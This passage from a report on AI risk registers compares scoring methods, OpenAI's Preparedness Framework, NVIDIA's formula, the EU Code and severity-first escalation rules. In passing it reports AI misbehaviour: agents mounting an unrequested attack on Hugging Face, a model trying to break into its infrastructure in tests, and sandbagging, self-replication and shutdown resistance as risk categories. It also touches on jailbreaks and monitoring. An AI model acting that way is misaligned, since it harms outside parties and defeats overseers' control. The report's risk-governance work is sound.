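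Another approach is to ask AI models for estimates. Each week, for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), several leading models search the web, read sources and submit probabilities with short reasons. In September 2026, the median of four models was 0.47% for an AI catastrophe killing at least 10% of the population by the end of 2030. For 2050, their answers ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The institute justifies the method partly by the record of such models, one of which matched its best human forecasters on a benchmark in July. However, a benchmark can score only questions whose answers are already known, and no AI catastrophe has happened yet. The models could give a developer an inexpensive second opinion on an entry, but their estimates are not independent because they have read much of the same internet text.

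The most fundamental objection to this kind of scoring is that nobody can list all the possible harms. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that probabilities lose much of their meaning when analysts can't say what the events are. With a new drug, doctors know what liver damage looks like and only have to find out how often the drug causes it. With frontier AI, some of the worst outcomes may be ones nobody has imagined, and analysts tend to assume the future will resemble the past.

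Carpenter and colleagues propose that one group write detailed catastrophe scenarios and that a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate the likelihood and cost of each. There is a precedent in US terrorism insurance, where the government has asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. They expect detailed scenarios to curb excessive pessimism as well as complacency, because a vague fear may look less likely once someone has to spell out every step.

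*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends rough numbers on practical grounds. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials, but NASA still had to decide whether to launch. A developer is in the same position, since doing nothing about a risk is also a decision. If the developer leaves the likelihood blank, the entry will have no score and might get less attention than one with a bad estimate.

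Rough numbers are therefore worth having, as long as the register shows how rough they are. Carpenter and colleagues' objection still applies to the register as a whole, because even careful estimates for C and D give no information about a catastrophe that nobody has entered.

### Which way low confidence should move an entry

It is usually a mistake to give a catastrophic entry a lower priority because the evidence is weak, though people sometimes do so on the grounds that the danger is speculative. When the estimates of likelihood span several orders of magnitude, the high end raises the average far more than the low end reduces it. Suppose C's likelihood is equally likely to be 0.1%, 1% or 10%. The middle figure is 1%, but the average is 3.7%, which raises the expected loss from $100 million to $370 million a year. On the invented scale, C's likelihood rating rises from 1 to 2 and its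 score from 5 to 10.

Uncertainty doesn't always raise the average. If C's range were 0.5% to 1.5%, with each end equally likely, the average would still be 1%. If the estimate were implausibly high, more doubt should lower it. A register that multiplied every low-confidence score by 1.5 would therefore be wrong about half the time. Using the average of the plausible range is better, because it exceeds the original estimate only when the range is skewed upward.

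Low confidence is also a reason to look for better evidence. Suppose a security upgrade would cost $60 million a year and halve the chance of theft.

| True yearly likelihood of C | Loss avoided per year | Net benefit of the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $5 million | −$55 million |
| 1% | $50 million | −$10 million |
| 10% | $500 million | +$440 million |
| Average | $185 million | +$125 million |

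An owner who looked only at the middle figure of 1% would reject the upgrade, although it is worth $125 million a year on average. If the developer could find out the true likelihood first, it would buy the upgrade only in the 10% case, for an average benefit of about $147 million a year. Finding out is therefore worth up to $22 million a year. Since the upgrade is already worth buying on average, the developer should probably buy it now and pay for the study as well.

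A serious objection is that raising an entry's priority when its evidence is weak rewards ignorance. An owner who wants a bigger budget has a reason not to collect evidence, and anyone can fill the register with imagined disasters that nobody can disprove. Philosophers call the extreme version Pascal's mugging, in which someone claims a harm so enormous that even a tiny probability of it outweighs everything else. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that the probabilities people claim for AI disasters are far from tiny. This is a fair reply for C and D, but not for every scenario someone might add to a register.

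Ignoring confidence rewards ignorance too, and probably more often. An owner who never tests the network can keep writing 1%, or one in a million, and the entry stays off the board's agenda. The developer can reduce both incentives by making low confidence a burden for the owner. A "weak" rating on a catastrophic entry could require the owner to gather better evidence by a deadline and pay for it from their budget. The developer could also require a specific causal path before accepting a new entry, which would keep out most of the speculative catastrophes. Mastrandrea and colleagues recommend a similar filter for the IPCC, asking authors to report low-confidence findings only in areas of major concern and to explain why.

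A deadline works only if there is evidence to find. Hired attackers could show how easy it is to get into the network, but C might still have a "weak" rating after a year of study, because much of the missing data would have to come from thefts that have not happened. The developer would then have to decide using the range it has, perhaps by adding a safety margin to the likelihood or by sending C to the board because of its impact alone.

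## Combining the dimensions into one priority

A register that rates irreversibility, speed of onset and evidence gives directors more information than one that rates only likelihood and impact, but someone still has to decide which entries they read first. The developer could add the new ratings to the old score, multiply the score by them, require a priority entry to meet several conditions, or show the columns side by side without a total. These methods can rank the same entries very differently.

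### Adding points or multiplying

The simplest change is to give a bonus to harms that nobody can repair. In the invented register, only the theft of the weights (entry C) has the top irreversibility level of 5. Its likelihood-times-impact score is also 5. Adding 3 points for irreversibility gives C a score of 8, and doubling the original score gives 10, so both leave it below the board's threshold of 12. Tripling the original score gives 15, which is enough to send C to the board.

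C needs at least 7 extra points or a multiplier of at least 2.4 to reach the board. The developer has no evidence that irreversibility should add 7 points rather than 3, or triple a score rather than double it, so whoever picks the weight decides whether the board hears about the theft.

A bonus for irreversibility level 5 alone also doesn't raise the score of entry D, the agent that attacks outside systems, because that entry is at level 4. The developer could avoid this by multiplying every score by its irreversibility level, for a maximum score of 125.

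| Entry | Likelihood × impact | Irreversibility | 3 points added at level 5 | Tripled at level 5 | Score × irreversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: wrong refund advice | 12 | 2 | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| B: day-long outage | 9 | 3 | 9 | 9 | 27 |
| C: theft of weights | 5 | 5 | 8 | 15 | 25 |
| D: agent attacks outside systems | 10 | 4 | 10 | 10 | 40 |

In the last column, D comes first but the outage ranks above the theft. The threshold would also have to change. If it stayed at 12, all four entries would go to the board, and if it rose to 60, in proportion to the scale, none would.

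A weight is easier to defend when the developer applies it to expected loss. Tripling C's expected loss would mean that the developer cares as much about $1 of permanent loss as about $3 of repairable loss, and directors can debate whether that ratio is right. The weight would also matter much less, because tripling adds only about 0.5 on the logarithmic scale described earlier. C would go from 8.0 to 8.5, but it was already above that scale's threshold of 7, so the board would see it even without the weight. The weight matters so much in the original register mainly because the original score is so inaccurate.

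### Compensation and double counting

When a register adds ratings, a low value in one column can offset a high value in another, which decision analysts call compensation. The table adds the four ratings from earlier sections and includes the gradual concentration of power, with an assumed irreversibility of 5.

| Entry | Likelihood | Impact | Irreversibility | Velocity | Sum without velocity | Sum with velocity |
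|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: wrong refund advice | 4 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 9 | 14 |
| B: day-long outage | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 14 |
| C: theft of weights | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 11 | 16 |
| D: agent attacks outside systems | 2 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 11 | 15 |
| Gradual concentration of power | 2 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 12 | 13 |

Adding the ratings ranks C and D above the two ordinary entries, which improves on the original register. But the concentration of power drops from first place to last when velocity is included, because its low velocity rating offsets its high irreversibility rating. Some offsetting is reasonable, since an unlikely harm should count for less than an equally bad likely one, but slowness alone doesn't make a harm smaller.

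A plain sum also has weights, because it counts each column equally. A step on the likelihood scale is roughly a tenfold change in frequency, so the sum treats one extra level of irreversibility as equivalent to a tenfold rise in frequency. The board might agree with that trade-off, but it probably doesn't realize that adding the scores implies it.

Double counting happens when two columns partly measure the same thing. Irreversibility overlaps with impact, as its scale showed. Speed overlaps with residual likelihood, because D's owner already gets no credit for monitoring when an attack is fast. Confidence can also be double counted. Averaging over C's plausible range already doubles its score to 10, so multiplying by 1.5 for weak evidence would count the same uncertainty again and raise the score to 15.

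Double counting is worth removing even though it would raise the scores of catastrophic entries, because it would raise the score of any entry whose columns overlap, whether or not the increase is justified. An owner who noticed could fairly ask for the score to be lowered again.

### NVIDIA's formula

The chipmaker NVIDIA has published a formula that both adds and multiplies. Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, score each hazard like this:

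risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

They call the first bracket severity and the second observability. Each factor takes one of a few fixed values:

| Factor | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Frequency | very low probability 1, low 2, medium 3, high 4 |
| Duration | transient 0.5, intermittent 1, permanent 2 |
| Speed of onset | gradual or cumulative 0.5, rapid 1, instantaneous 2 |
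| Detectability | easily detectable 0.5, hard to detect 1, latent fault 2 |
| Predictability | localised 0.5, uniform 1, random 2 |

The lowest possible score is 1 × 1 × 1 = 1, and the highest is 4 × 4 × 4 = 64.

The formula does not include the size of the harm, so the theft of the weights would score the same whether it cost $10 or $10 billion. A warehouse robot that scratches a floor and one that kills a worker would both get the maximum severity of 4, because both harms are permanent and instantaneous.

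Rare hazards also have a low maximum score. A hazard with very low probability can score at most 1 × 4 × 4 = 16, even if it is permanent, instantaneous, latent and random. A frequent hazard that is intermittent, instantaneous, hard to detect and uniform scores 4 × 3 × 2 = 24. The wrong refund advice could plausibly fit that description. Even if the errors were easy to detect, it would score 18, which is more than C can score.

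The severity bracket also lets a high score on one dimension offset a low score on another. A permanent harm that builds up gradually gets 2 + 0.5 = 2.5, while an intermittent one that strikes instantly gets 1 + 2 = 3. The brackets probably involve some double counting too, because an undetectable fault tends to last longer.

Simkin and colleagues illustrate the method with a template in which a model spreads disinformation. Blocking toxic prompts, limiting how fast users can send requests, and watermarking the output lower the hazard's score from 49 to 5. But no combination of the listed values gives 49. Each bracket can total only 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3 or 4, so the nearest possible scores are 48 and 64. To get 49, both brackets would have to total 3.5 at the highest frequency. The document does not explain the figure, which may be a placeholder.

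NVIDIA uses a single scale because people perceive risks differently, so the exact size of one score means little. Simkin and colleagues think comparing relative levels across models and types of risk is more useful to engineers who have to make trade-offs. This is reasonable for comparing one hazard before and after a new control, because the size of the harm often stays the same, but it is a poor basis for comparing a privacy problem with a biological weapon.

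NVIDIA uses a separate rating, not the formula, to determine who has to approve a model. It rates each model from 1 to 5 on its intended use, its capabilities and its autonomy, and takes the highest of the three. A model rated 5 needs approval from an independent committee, such as the company's AI ethics committee, and a model rated 4 needs it from the head of the business unit. Ordinary safeguards can't lower the rating, but technical restrictions on what the model can be used for may.

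Taking the highest rating prevents low ratings on some dimensions from offsetting a high rating on another. An object detector for a shop gets a 1 for its use and a 1 for its capabilities, but if it acts as an autonomous agent without user approval, it gets a 5 for autonomy and goes to the committee. Averaging the three ratings would give it 2.3. NVIDIA's approval rule therefore suits catastrophic risks better than its formula does, and a register could use the same approach.

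### OpenAI's five conditions

Instead of calculating a total, a developer can set several conditions and give priority only to risks that meet all of them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses this method to choose "Tracked Categories", the areas of capability that it tests most closely and prepares safeguards for in advance. A capability qualifies if the risk it creates is:

- plausible, meaning that someone can identify a causal path from frontier AI to severe harm;
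- measurable, meaning that OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capability that closely track the potential for the harm;
- severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage;
- net new, meaning that nobody could cause the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools available in about 2021;
- instantaneous or irremediable, meaning that people feel the harm at once or that no feasible measure could repair it.

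Three areas qualified: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Five others became "Research Categories", which OpenAI studies but has not yet given their own thresholds. These include autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself, acquires resources and resists shutdown, and sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms in tests.

The last condition handles slow harms better than NVIDIA's sum does. Because it uses "or", a harm that takes years still qualifies if nobody can repair it, whereas in the sum its slowness can offset its permanence. The problem is that the five conditions are joined by "and", so a risk that fails one is excluded however strongly it meets the other four.

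"Measurable" differs from the other conditions because it describes the evidence rather than the danger. It can exclude the risks with the weakest evidence, even though the lack of a good test does not make a risk smaller. OpenAI's description of autonomous replication covers activities that together cause severe harm, but the company left it out of the Tracked Categories because its threat models were "not yet sufficiently mature". Sandbagging is an even harder case because a model that hides its abilities makes the tests for every other category less reliable.

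The conditions are meant for broad areas of capability, and they would work badly as a filter for register entries:

| Condition | C: theft of weights | D: agent attacks outside systems | Gradual concentration of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Measurable | Partly, for the help the model gives with weapons | Partly, for its hacking skill | No |
| Severe | Not at $10 billion | Not at $2 billion | Only if it also kills thousands or wrecks an economy |
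| Net new | Yes | Yes | Perhaps |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Yes | Yes | Yes |

None of the three would clearly pass. OpenAI's process would still cover much of C and D, because it tracks biological and cyber capabilities however much harm a particular incident might cause. It does not cover the concentration of power. The definition of severe harm, which counts deaths, injuries and financial losses, also leaves out the loss of political freedom.

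Requiring several conditions also makes it more likely that assessors will wrongly drop a risk. If they judge each condition correctly nine times out of ten and their mistakes are independent, a risk that really meets all five will pass only 59% of the time (0.9^5). NVIDIA's highest-rating rule has the opposite fault, since one mistaken 5 sends a harmless model to the committee. For catastrophic risks, wrongly dropping a risk is usually worse than wasting an hour of a committee's time.

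OpenAI has sensible reasons for being selective. It argues that only a limited number of capabilities could create new risks of severe harm, and that a high bar gives the worst risks the attention they deserve. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the five conditions as a way to pick out the capabilities it should prepare for. Sandhini Agarwal, a safety researcher at the company, said in Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) that the framework was meant for catastrophic risks and was "not the be-all, end-all of safety at OpenAI".

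The "measurable" criterion also has a practical justification. Under the framework, a company may not release a model that reaches a "High" threshold until its safeguards are good enough, and it can't apply that rule without a way to tell when a model has reached the threshold. OpenAI also promises to develop threat models and tests for the Research Categories, and some of these categories already have consequences. For example, if a model reaches a threshold in a Tracked Category, its safeguards must hold up against any tendency to undermine them that testers have found.

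In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi says he thinks the whole approach is wrong because it defends only against dangers that someone can describe in detail. The second version of the framework dropped the first version's category for "unknown unknowns". OpenAI can still revise the framework when a new danger becomes known, but he argues that the category was useful because nobody had to identify the danger first. He also wanted autonomy and autonomous replication to stay among the tracked risks, since both were advancing quickly.

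The attack on Hugging Face somewhat supports his view on autonomy. OpenAI's agents carried out a long attack that nobody had told them to make, which is close to the framework's description of "long-range autonomy", a Research Category. But the framework did cover the hacking skill behind the attack, since cybersecurity was already a Tracked Category.

His other main complaint is that OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. The company said that persuasion risks did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of them needed a society-wide response. Thezvi suspects that the last condition was the real obstacle. He accepts part of the reasoning behind it, because people have less need to prepare for a harm they can deal with after it starts. But a sufficiently persuasive model could convince its victims that nothing was wrong, so a harm that looked reversible would never be reversed.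 This is a good objection to the usual way of scoring reversibility, which assumes that someone will want to repair the harm.

ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, is more favourable about the structure, which it calls more sensible than the old version's, but finds the content inadequate for misaligned models. It also points out that the framework gives no level of assurance for safeguards. A risk can therefore meet all five conditions and still end in a judgement about whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" it, with no number attached.

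The conditions may not last, because OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, much of which dates from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI was still using the framework on 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* named Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI based that decision on tests of whether Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems. The conditions worked as intended in this case, which involved a danger that OpenAI knows how to test.

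### The EU Code's two stages

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign voluntarily, uses speed and irreversibility at one stage but does not ask for them at the next. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a signatory first identifies the systemic risks of its model, meaning large-scale risks that come with the most advanced capabilities. Appendix 1.2.2 lists six characteristics that help with this:

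- the risk grows with the model's capabilities;
- it grows with the model's reach;
- it can materialise rapidly, perhaps faster than anyone can respond;
- it can set off other risks or chain reactions;
- it is difficult or impossible to reverse;
- a few people or events can cause a disproportionate amount of harm.

Signatories do not add these up, and a risk does not have to show all six. Every signatory's list includes four risks regardless of how many they show: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation covers much of what OpenAI removed from its framework, so a developer that follows the Code can't exclude persuasion on the grounds that it fails a condition.

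The signatory then has to estimate each risk, but Measure 3.4 requires only the probability and severity of harm. The estimate may be a score, a matrix or a probability distribution. One of the Code's examples is a matrix cell with "unlikely" probability and "high" impact. A developer could note at the first stage that a theft of model weights would be fast and irreversible, then report it in the same cell as a slow, easily repaired harm.

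Measure 3.4 requires signatories to take their earlier findings into account but leaves the method to them. They could treat permanence as part of severity, and speed as a reason to give less credit to safeguards when estimating probability. This would avoid double counting and fit the EU's AI Act, which defines risk in terms of probability and severity. But a reader who sees only the ratings "unlikely" and "high" can't tell whether the developer considered permanence or speed in this way.

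The Code gives uncertainty a clearer role by requiring signatories to add a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin allows for possible errors, such as tests that failed to bring out a model's full abilities or safeguards that someone might get around. The Code also requires measurable tiers for the four listed risks, so it shares OpenAI's preference for things that developers can test. But a risk that is hard to measure stays on the list, and the developer has to find a way to measure it.

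### Columns without a total

A register can also show its columns side by side and leave out the total. For the invented register, this works surprisingly well:

| Entry | Expected yearly loss | Irreversibility | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| C: theft of weights | $100 million | 5 | Weak |
| D: agent attacks outside systems | $100 million | 4 | Weak |
| B: day-long outage | $5 million | 3 | Medium |
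| A: wrong refund advice | $0.5 million | 2 | Strong |

If weak evidence counts as a reason for attention, each entry is at least as worrying in every column as the one below it. Any set of positive weights would therefore give the same order, so there is no need to choose weights. Likelihood and impact don't have their own columns because expected loss already combines them. Speed doesn't have one because it was already used to decide how much credit the safeguards get.

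The columns will sometimes rank entries differently. Suppose the developer also loses $150 million a year to card fraud, which it can repair within a day and measure precisely. The fraud has a larger expected loss than the theft, but the theft is harder to reverse and the evidence about it is weaker. With separate columns, the directors can see this tradeoff and decide which matters more, whereas with a single total the scoring formula would already have settled it.

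Extra columns make it more common for two entries to conflict, with each worse than the other on at least one column. If three columns were unrelated, one entry in a pair would be worse than the other on all three only a quarter of the time. With five, this falls to about 6%. A developer should therefore add a column only if it could change what the board does.

Leaving out the total also removes the escalation threshold, which is the larger problem. Directors can compare four rows but not 400, so someone has to choose which rows they see. A risk manager who chooses by instinct is still weighting the dimensions, and those weights are harder to challenge than a published formula. A register without a total needs an explicit rule for which entries go to the board, and that rule could depend on a single column.

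## Rules that escalate by severity whatever the likelihood

A severity-first rule sends an entry to a more senior decision-maker because of how bad the harm would be, whatever its likelihood score. The obvious column to base it on is impact. If every entry with an impact rating of 5 went to the board, the directors would see the entries for theft of the weights (C) and the agent that attacks outside systems (D), without anyone first having to agree on whether C's likelihood is 0.1% or 10%.

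The rule needs more than a cut-off, though. It should state:

- the trigger, including whether impact means the harm before or after safeguards;
- who can accept the risk, order changes or stop the activity;
- what evidence would release the entry, so that it goes back to its owner;
- when the decision-maker will look at it again, and which events bring that date forward.

The release evidence is the easiest part to forget. If a rule doesn't specify it, an entry stays with the board indefinitely or until the directors lose interest.

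### How older rules treat a severe but unlikely harm

Under Principle 24 of the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a company that can't address all its harms at once should start with the most severe ones and those that a delay would make irremediable. The principle doesn't mention likelihood. In its commentary, severity is relative to the other harms the company has identified, so there is always a worst entry, even if that entry is unpaid overtime. The principle sets the order in which to address harms but doesn't specify who has to decide, so it would put C at the top of the list without necessarily sending it to a director.

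The US military's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, defines a catastrophic hazard as one that could cause a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million. A matrix combines severity with probability, and the resulting risk level determines who may accept the risk. The programme manager may accept a medium risk, but only the service's most senior acquisition official may accept a high one.

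A catastrophic hazard in the lowest probability category, "improbable", counts as a medium risk. The standard's example figures put that category below one in a million over the life of the item. At 1% a year, C would be a high risk and would be escalated to the most senior level. If its owner claimed a probability of one in two million, the programme manager could accept it. A catastrophic risk can therefore still go without senior review if its estimated probability is low enough.

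The same standard's approach to software is a better model for an AI register. It calls the probability that a software function will fail "difficult at best" to determine, and replaces probability with the degree of control the software has over the hardware. Software that can cause a catastrophe on its own, with no time for anyone to intervene, gets the top criticality level whatever its failure rate. The team must then analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and test it in depth for safety. If the team leaves any of this work undone, it must record the risk as high. The release evidence is therefore a list of completed work rather than a probability estimate.

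Regulators of large aircraft use both kinds of test. Under the European certification rules for aircraft systems, a catastrophic failure condition, which usually means losing the aircraft and many of the people on it, must be extremely improbable and must not result from a single failure. The US Federal Aviation Administration wrote the single-failure ban into its own version in 2024. "Extremely improbable" means about one in a billion per flight hour. The European guidance derives this figure from a historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours, of which roughly a tenth came from aircraft systems. It assumes that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and divides the allowance equally among them:

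(10^−6 × 0.1) ÷ 100 = 10^−9

The ban on single failures applies whatever the probability. If one broken valve could bring down the aircraft, the manufacturer has to change the design, even if it can show that the valve fails only once in a trillion hours. The ban guards against the flawed arguments that Ord and colleagues worry about, because the estimate for the valve may be wrong. C would fail the same test if one stolen password could get past every control protecting the weights. But an aircraft that crashes only after several independent failures can pass on a low enough probability alone, so the rule doesn't escalate every catastrophic condition to someone senior.

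Car engineers use failure mode and effects analysis to list the ways a part can fail and rate each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detection (a 10 for detection means that the failure is very hard to detect). They used to multiply the three ratings. In 2019, the American and German industry associations replaced this calculation with a table that assigns each combination of ratings a high, medium or low priority for action.

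A failure with a severity of 10, an occurrence of 2 and a detection of 7 has a product of 140. A failure rated 5, 6 and 6 on the same scales has a product of 180. The second failure ranks higher by product, but the table gives it a medium priority and the first a high one. A team with a high-priority failure has to improve its controls or write down why they are already adequate.

Even this table gives some severe failures a low priority. If occurrence is 1, the priority is low whatever the severity, although the associations' handbook reserves an occurrence of 1 for causes that the design has in effect eliminated. If occurrence is 2 or 3, a failure with a severity of 10 has a high priority when detection is 7 or worse, but a low one when detection is 4 or better. C's owner could therefore reduce its priority to low by claiming a better detection rating for monitoring, so the register should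 first require a check that the monitoring would be fast enough.

| Rule | Consequence of a catastrophic rating | If the harm is very unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| UN Guiding Principle 24 | The company deals with it first | No change |
| MIL-STD-882E, general matrix | Usually, someone senior must accept the risk | The programme manager can accept it |
| MIL-STD-882E, autonomous software | The most demanding analysis and testing | No change |
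| Large-aircraft certification | No single failure may cause it, and it must be extremely improbable | A single failure is still banned, but a combination can pass |
| Car industry's 2019 table | Often a high priority for action | Low priority if occurrence is 1, or if it is 2 or 3 and detection is good |

### "Cannot rule out" decisions at Anthropic and OpenAI

AI developers usually base their thresholds on what a model can do, but tests often fail to show whether a model has reached one. In that case, a developer can treat the model as if it has reached the threshold. Like a severity-first rule, this triggers stricter safeguards without requiring an estimate of the likelihood of harm.

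When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its next level of safeguards without having established that the model had reached the threshold for them. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic said it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for every earlier model. The safeguards included filters aimed at weapons questions and tighter security for the model's weights. Anthropic did rule out the need for the level above. Its written policy at the time was to treat a model as having passed a threshold unless it could show that the model was below it.

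In February 2026, OpenAI applied the same reasoning to hacking. It had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, reached the High threshold for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, but treated the model as High because it couldn't rule this out. High covers models that automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. The safeguards included automated monitoring and restricted access to advanced capabilities, though critics disputed whether OpenAI had applied everything its framework required.

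OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision differently. According to Fortune (2026), he posted that this was the first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity. A register should record "reached" and "not ruled out" separately, because they call for different release evidence. If a developer couldn't rule out a capability, better tests might still do so, but not once the model has shown it.

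The next threshold, Critical, covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given a single high-level goal. Under the framework, OpenAI would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security standards for Critical models.

OpenAI had to use this part of the framework in August. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that, after a few days of internal tests and advice from experts, OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. The company paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security controls and extended its monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this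 as slowing development until the right safeguards were in place. Slowing development is weaker than halting it, unless the new controls counted as the missing Critical standard.

The rule still disrupted work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published 11 days later, reports that a significant number of workloads remained paused while engineers moved them to more secure systems. OpenAI also adopted a small "cannot rule out" rule for its monitoring. If an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. In June, the default had been the opposite, and responders looked at an alert about OpenAI's agents and let the run continue.

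On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. The model had scored 100% on a public test of writing exploits for known flaws, but some of the answers might have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system. The precautionary decision in August was right, and waiting for this evidence would have meant more than three weeks of work under weaker controls.

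The same announcement explained why OpenAI considered Astra safe enough to release:

- On tests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model.
- In simulated tests with tempting shortcuts, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the surrounding infrastructure 56% of the time, and Astra never did.
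- Only a small group of testers would initially get Astra's most advanced hacking abilities.

Astra still complied with about one forbidden request in twelve, so the case depends on the classifiers and monitoring around it. "Never" is hard to interpret because OpenAI didn't report how many simulated tests it ran, and the rule of three can't be applied without that number. These results are reasonable evidence of improvement over the earlier model, but the framework didn't set a threshold for them in advance.

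OpenAI released another Critical model besides Astra. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that on 5 November the company gave a small group of vetted customers a model built to find and exploit security flaws. In the framework's text, Critical first of all meant stopping, but within three months it had come to mean limited release with strong safeguards. Releasing the models may have been right in both cases, since defenders need such tools too. The releases show that automatic escalation determines only how closely a company has to examine a model, while the company's leaders still decide what to do next.

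At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, executives approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process. A Critical rating doesn't by itself transfer the decision to the board.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the "cannot rule out" rule as a safety margin the company has applied "out of an abundance of caution", so it isn't a firm commitment. OpenAI also treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better tools or prompts might bring out more. If it applied the rule literally, no test could ever rule anything out and every model would be Critical. Someone therefore has to judge how much doubt is enough to trigger the rule, and OpenAI hasn't published a figure.

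The rewritten framework that OpenAI promised in August might supply one, but the company does not appear to have published it by mid-November. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, and it then rated Astra under the old version. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated 18 November, describes some of the new practice. A model needs a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before it goes to customers. The company has also introduced safety cases, which are written arguments that a system is safe enough, and held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet the company's standards.

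### The safety margin in the EU Code

Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice must include a safety margin. Measure 4.1, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires the margin to allow for faulty tests, weak safeguards and changes in the source of the risk, such as a model becoming more capable after the assessment. It also lists the past accuracy of similar assessments as a consideration.

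Suppose a developer uses the eight-hour threshold for hacking tasks from METR's example framework. The developer finds that its earlier tests understated models' abilities by a factor of two, and it expects ability to double again before the next assessment. It would then need to act when a model succeeds at two-hour tasks:

8 hours ÷ 2 ÷ 2 = 2 hours

A further allowance for weak safeguards would lower the figure again. The Code sets no formula or minimum and requires only that the margin be "appropriate", so another developer could choose 10% and also claim to comply. But signatories must describe their margins to the EU's AI Office in a report on each model, along with the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate their justification. An official comparing several reports could at least see which developer has the smallest margin.

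Under Measure 4.2, if a risk is unacceptable or will foreseeably become so soon, the signatory must reduce it to an acceptable level before proceeding, for example by restricting or withdrawing the model and then assessing it again.

A margin is still weaker than a severity-first rule for a register, because it starts from an estimate of likelihood. If the invented developer multiplied every likelihood by three, D would rise from 5% to 15% and C from 1% to 3%. Both would have a likelihood rating of 2 and a score of 10, below the board's threshold of 12. C's likelihood would have to be multiplied by 20 to reach the threshold.

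### A rule for the invented register

The rule below is an illustration for the invented developer:

1. An entry goes to the board if someone can describe, step by step, how it could cause harm with an impact of 5, before any credit for safeguards. If the path is credible but the owner can't show that the harm would stay below that level, the entry counts as a 5.
2. Only the board can accept the risk. The owner presents the entry, and someone who doesn't report to the owner presents the strongest case against accepting it.
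3. The board returns the entry to its owner only on evidence that closes the path to catastrophe or caps the loss at $1 billion. The evidence has to survive the failure of any one safeguard. A low likelihood estimate isn't enough.
4. The board reviews the entry every quarter while its evidence is weak or medium, and once a year when it is strong. A new model, a failed safeguard or a similar incident at another company brings the review forward. If the board misses a review, its acceptance lapses and the activity stops.

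Entries C and D both have an impact of 5, so they go to the board and get quarterly reviews. The wrong refund advice (entry A) and the day-long outage (entry B) don't meet the trigger. A's old score of 12 would still send it to the board, so the developer should also replace the score threshold, perhaps by sending ordinary entries to a manager in order of expected loss.

The trigger could also include an irreversibility level of 5, but it should then require an impact of at least 4 too. Otherwise, the risk of an agent deleting a family's only photographs would be escalated to the board.

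C could come off the board's list if outside biologists found that the stolen weights would give no meaningful help with a weapon beyond what public tools already offer. They would have to test the model without its refusals, because thieves with the weights can train those away. C could also come off if public models caught up, because the theft would then add little harm, though the world would be no safer. Deleting the weights would also take C off the list.

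C would stay with the board even if test break-ins failed. If the developer hired 30 teams of attackers and none copied the weights, the rule of three says the chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 10%. With a 20% yearly chance of a serious attempt, C's likelihood could be up to 2% a year, twice what its owner wrote down. Lowering that upper limit to 1% would take 60 failed attempts by teams as good as the real thieves. Such tests are still worth paying for, because they improve the evidence rating and could qualify C for a yearly review.

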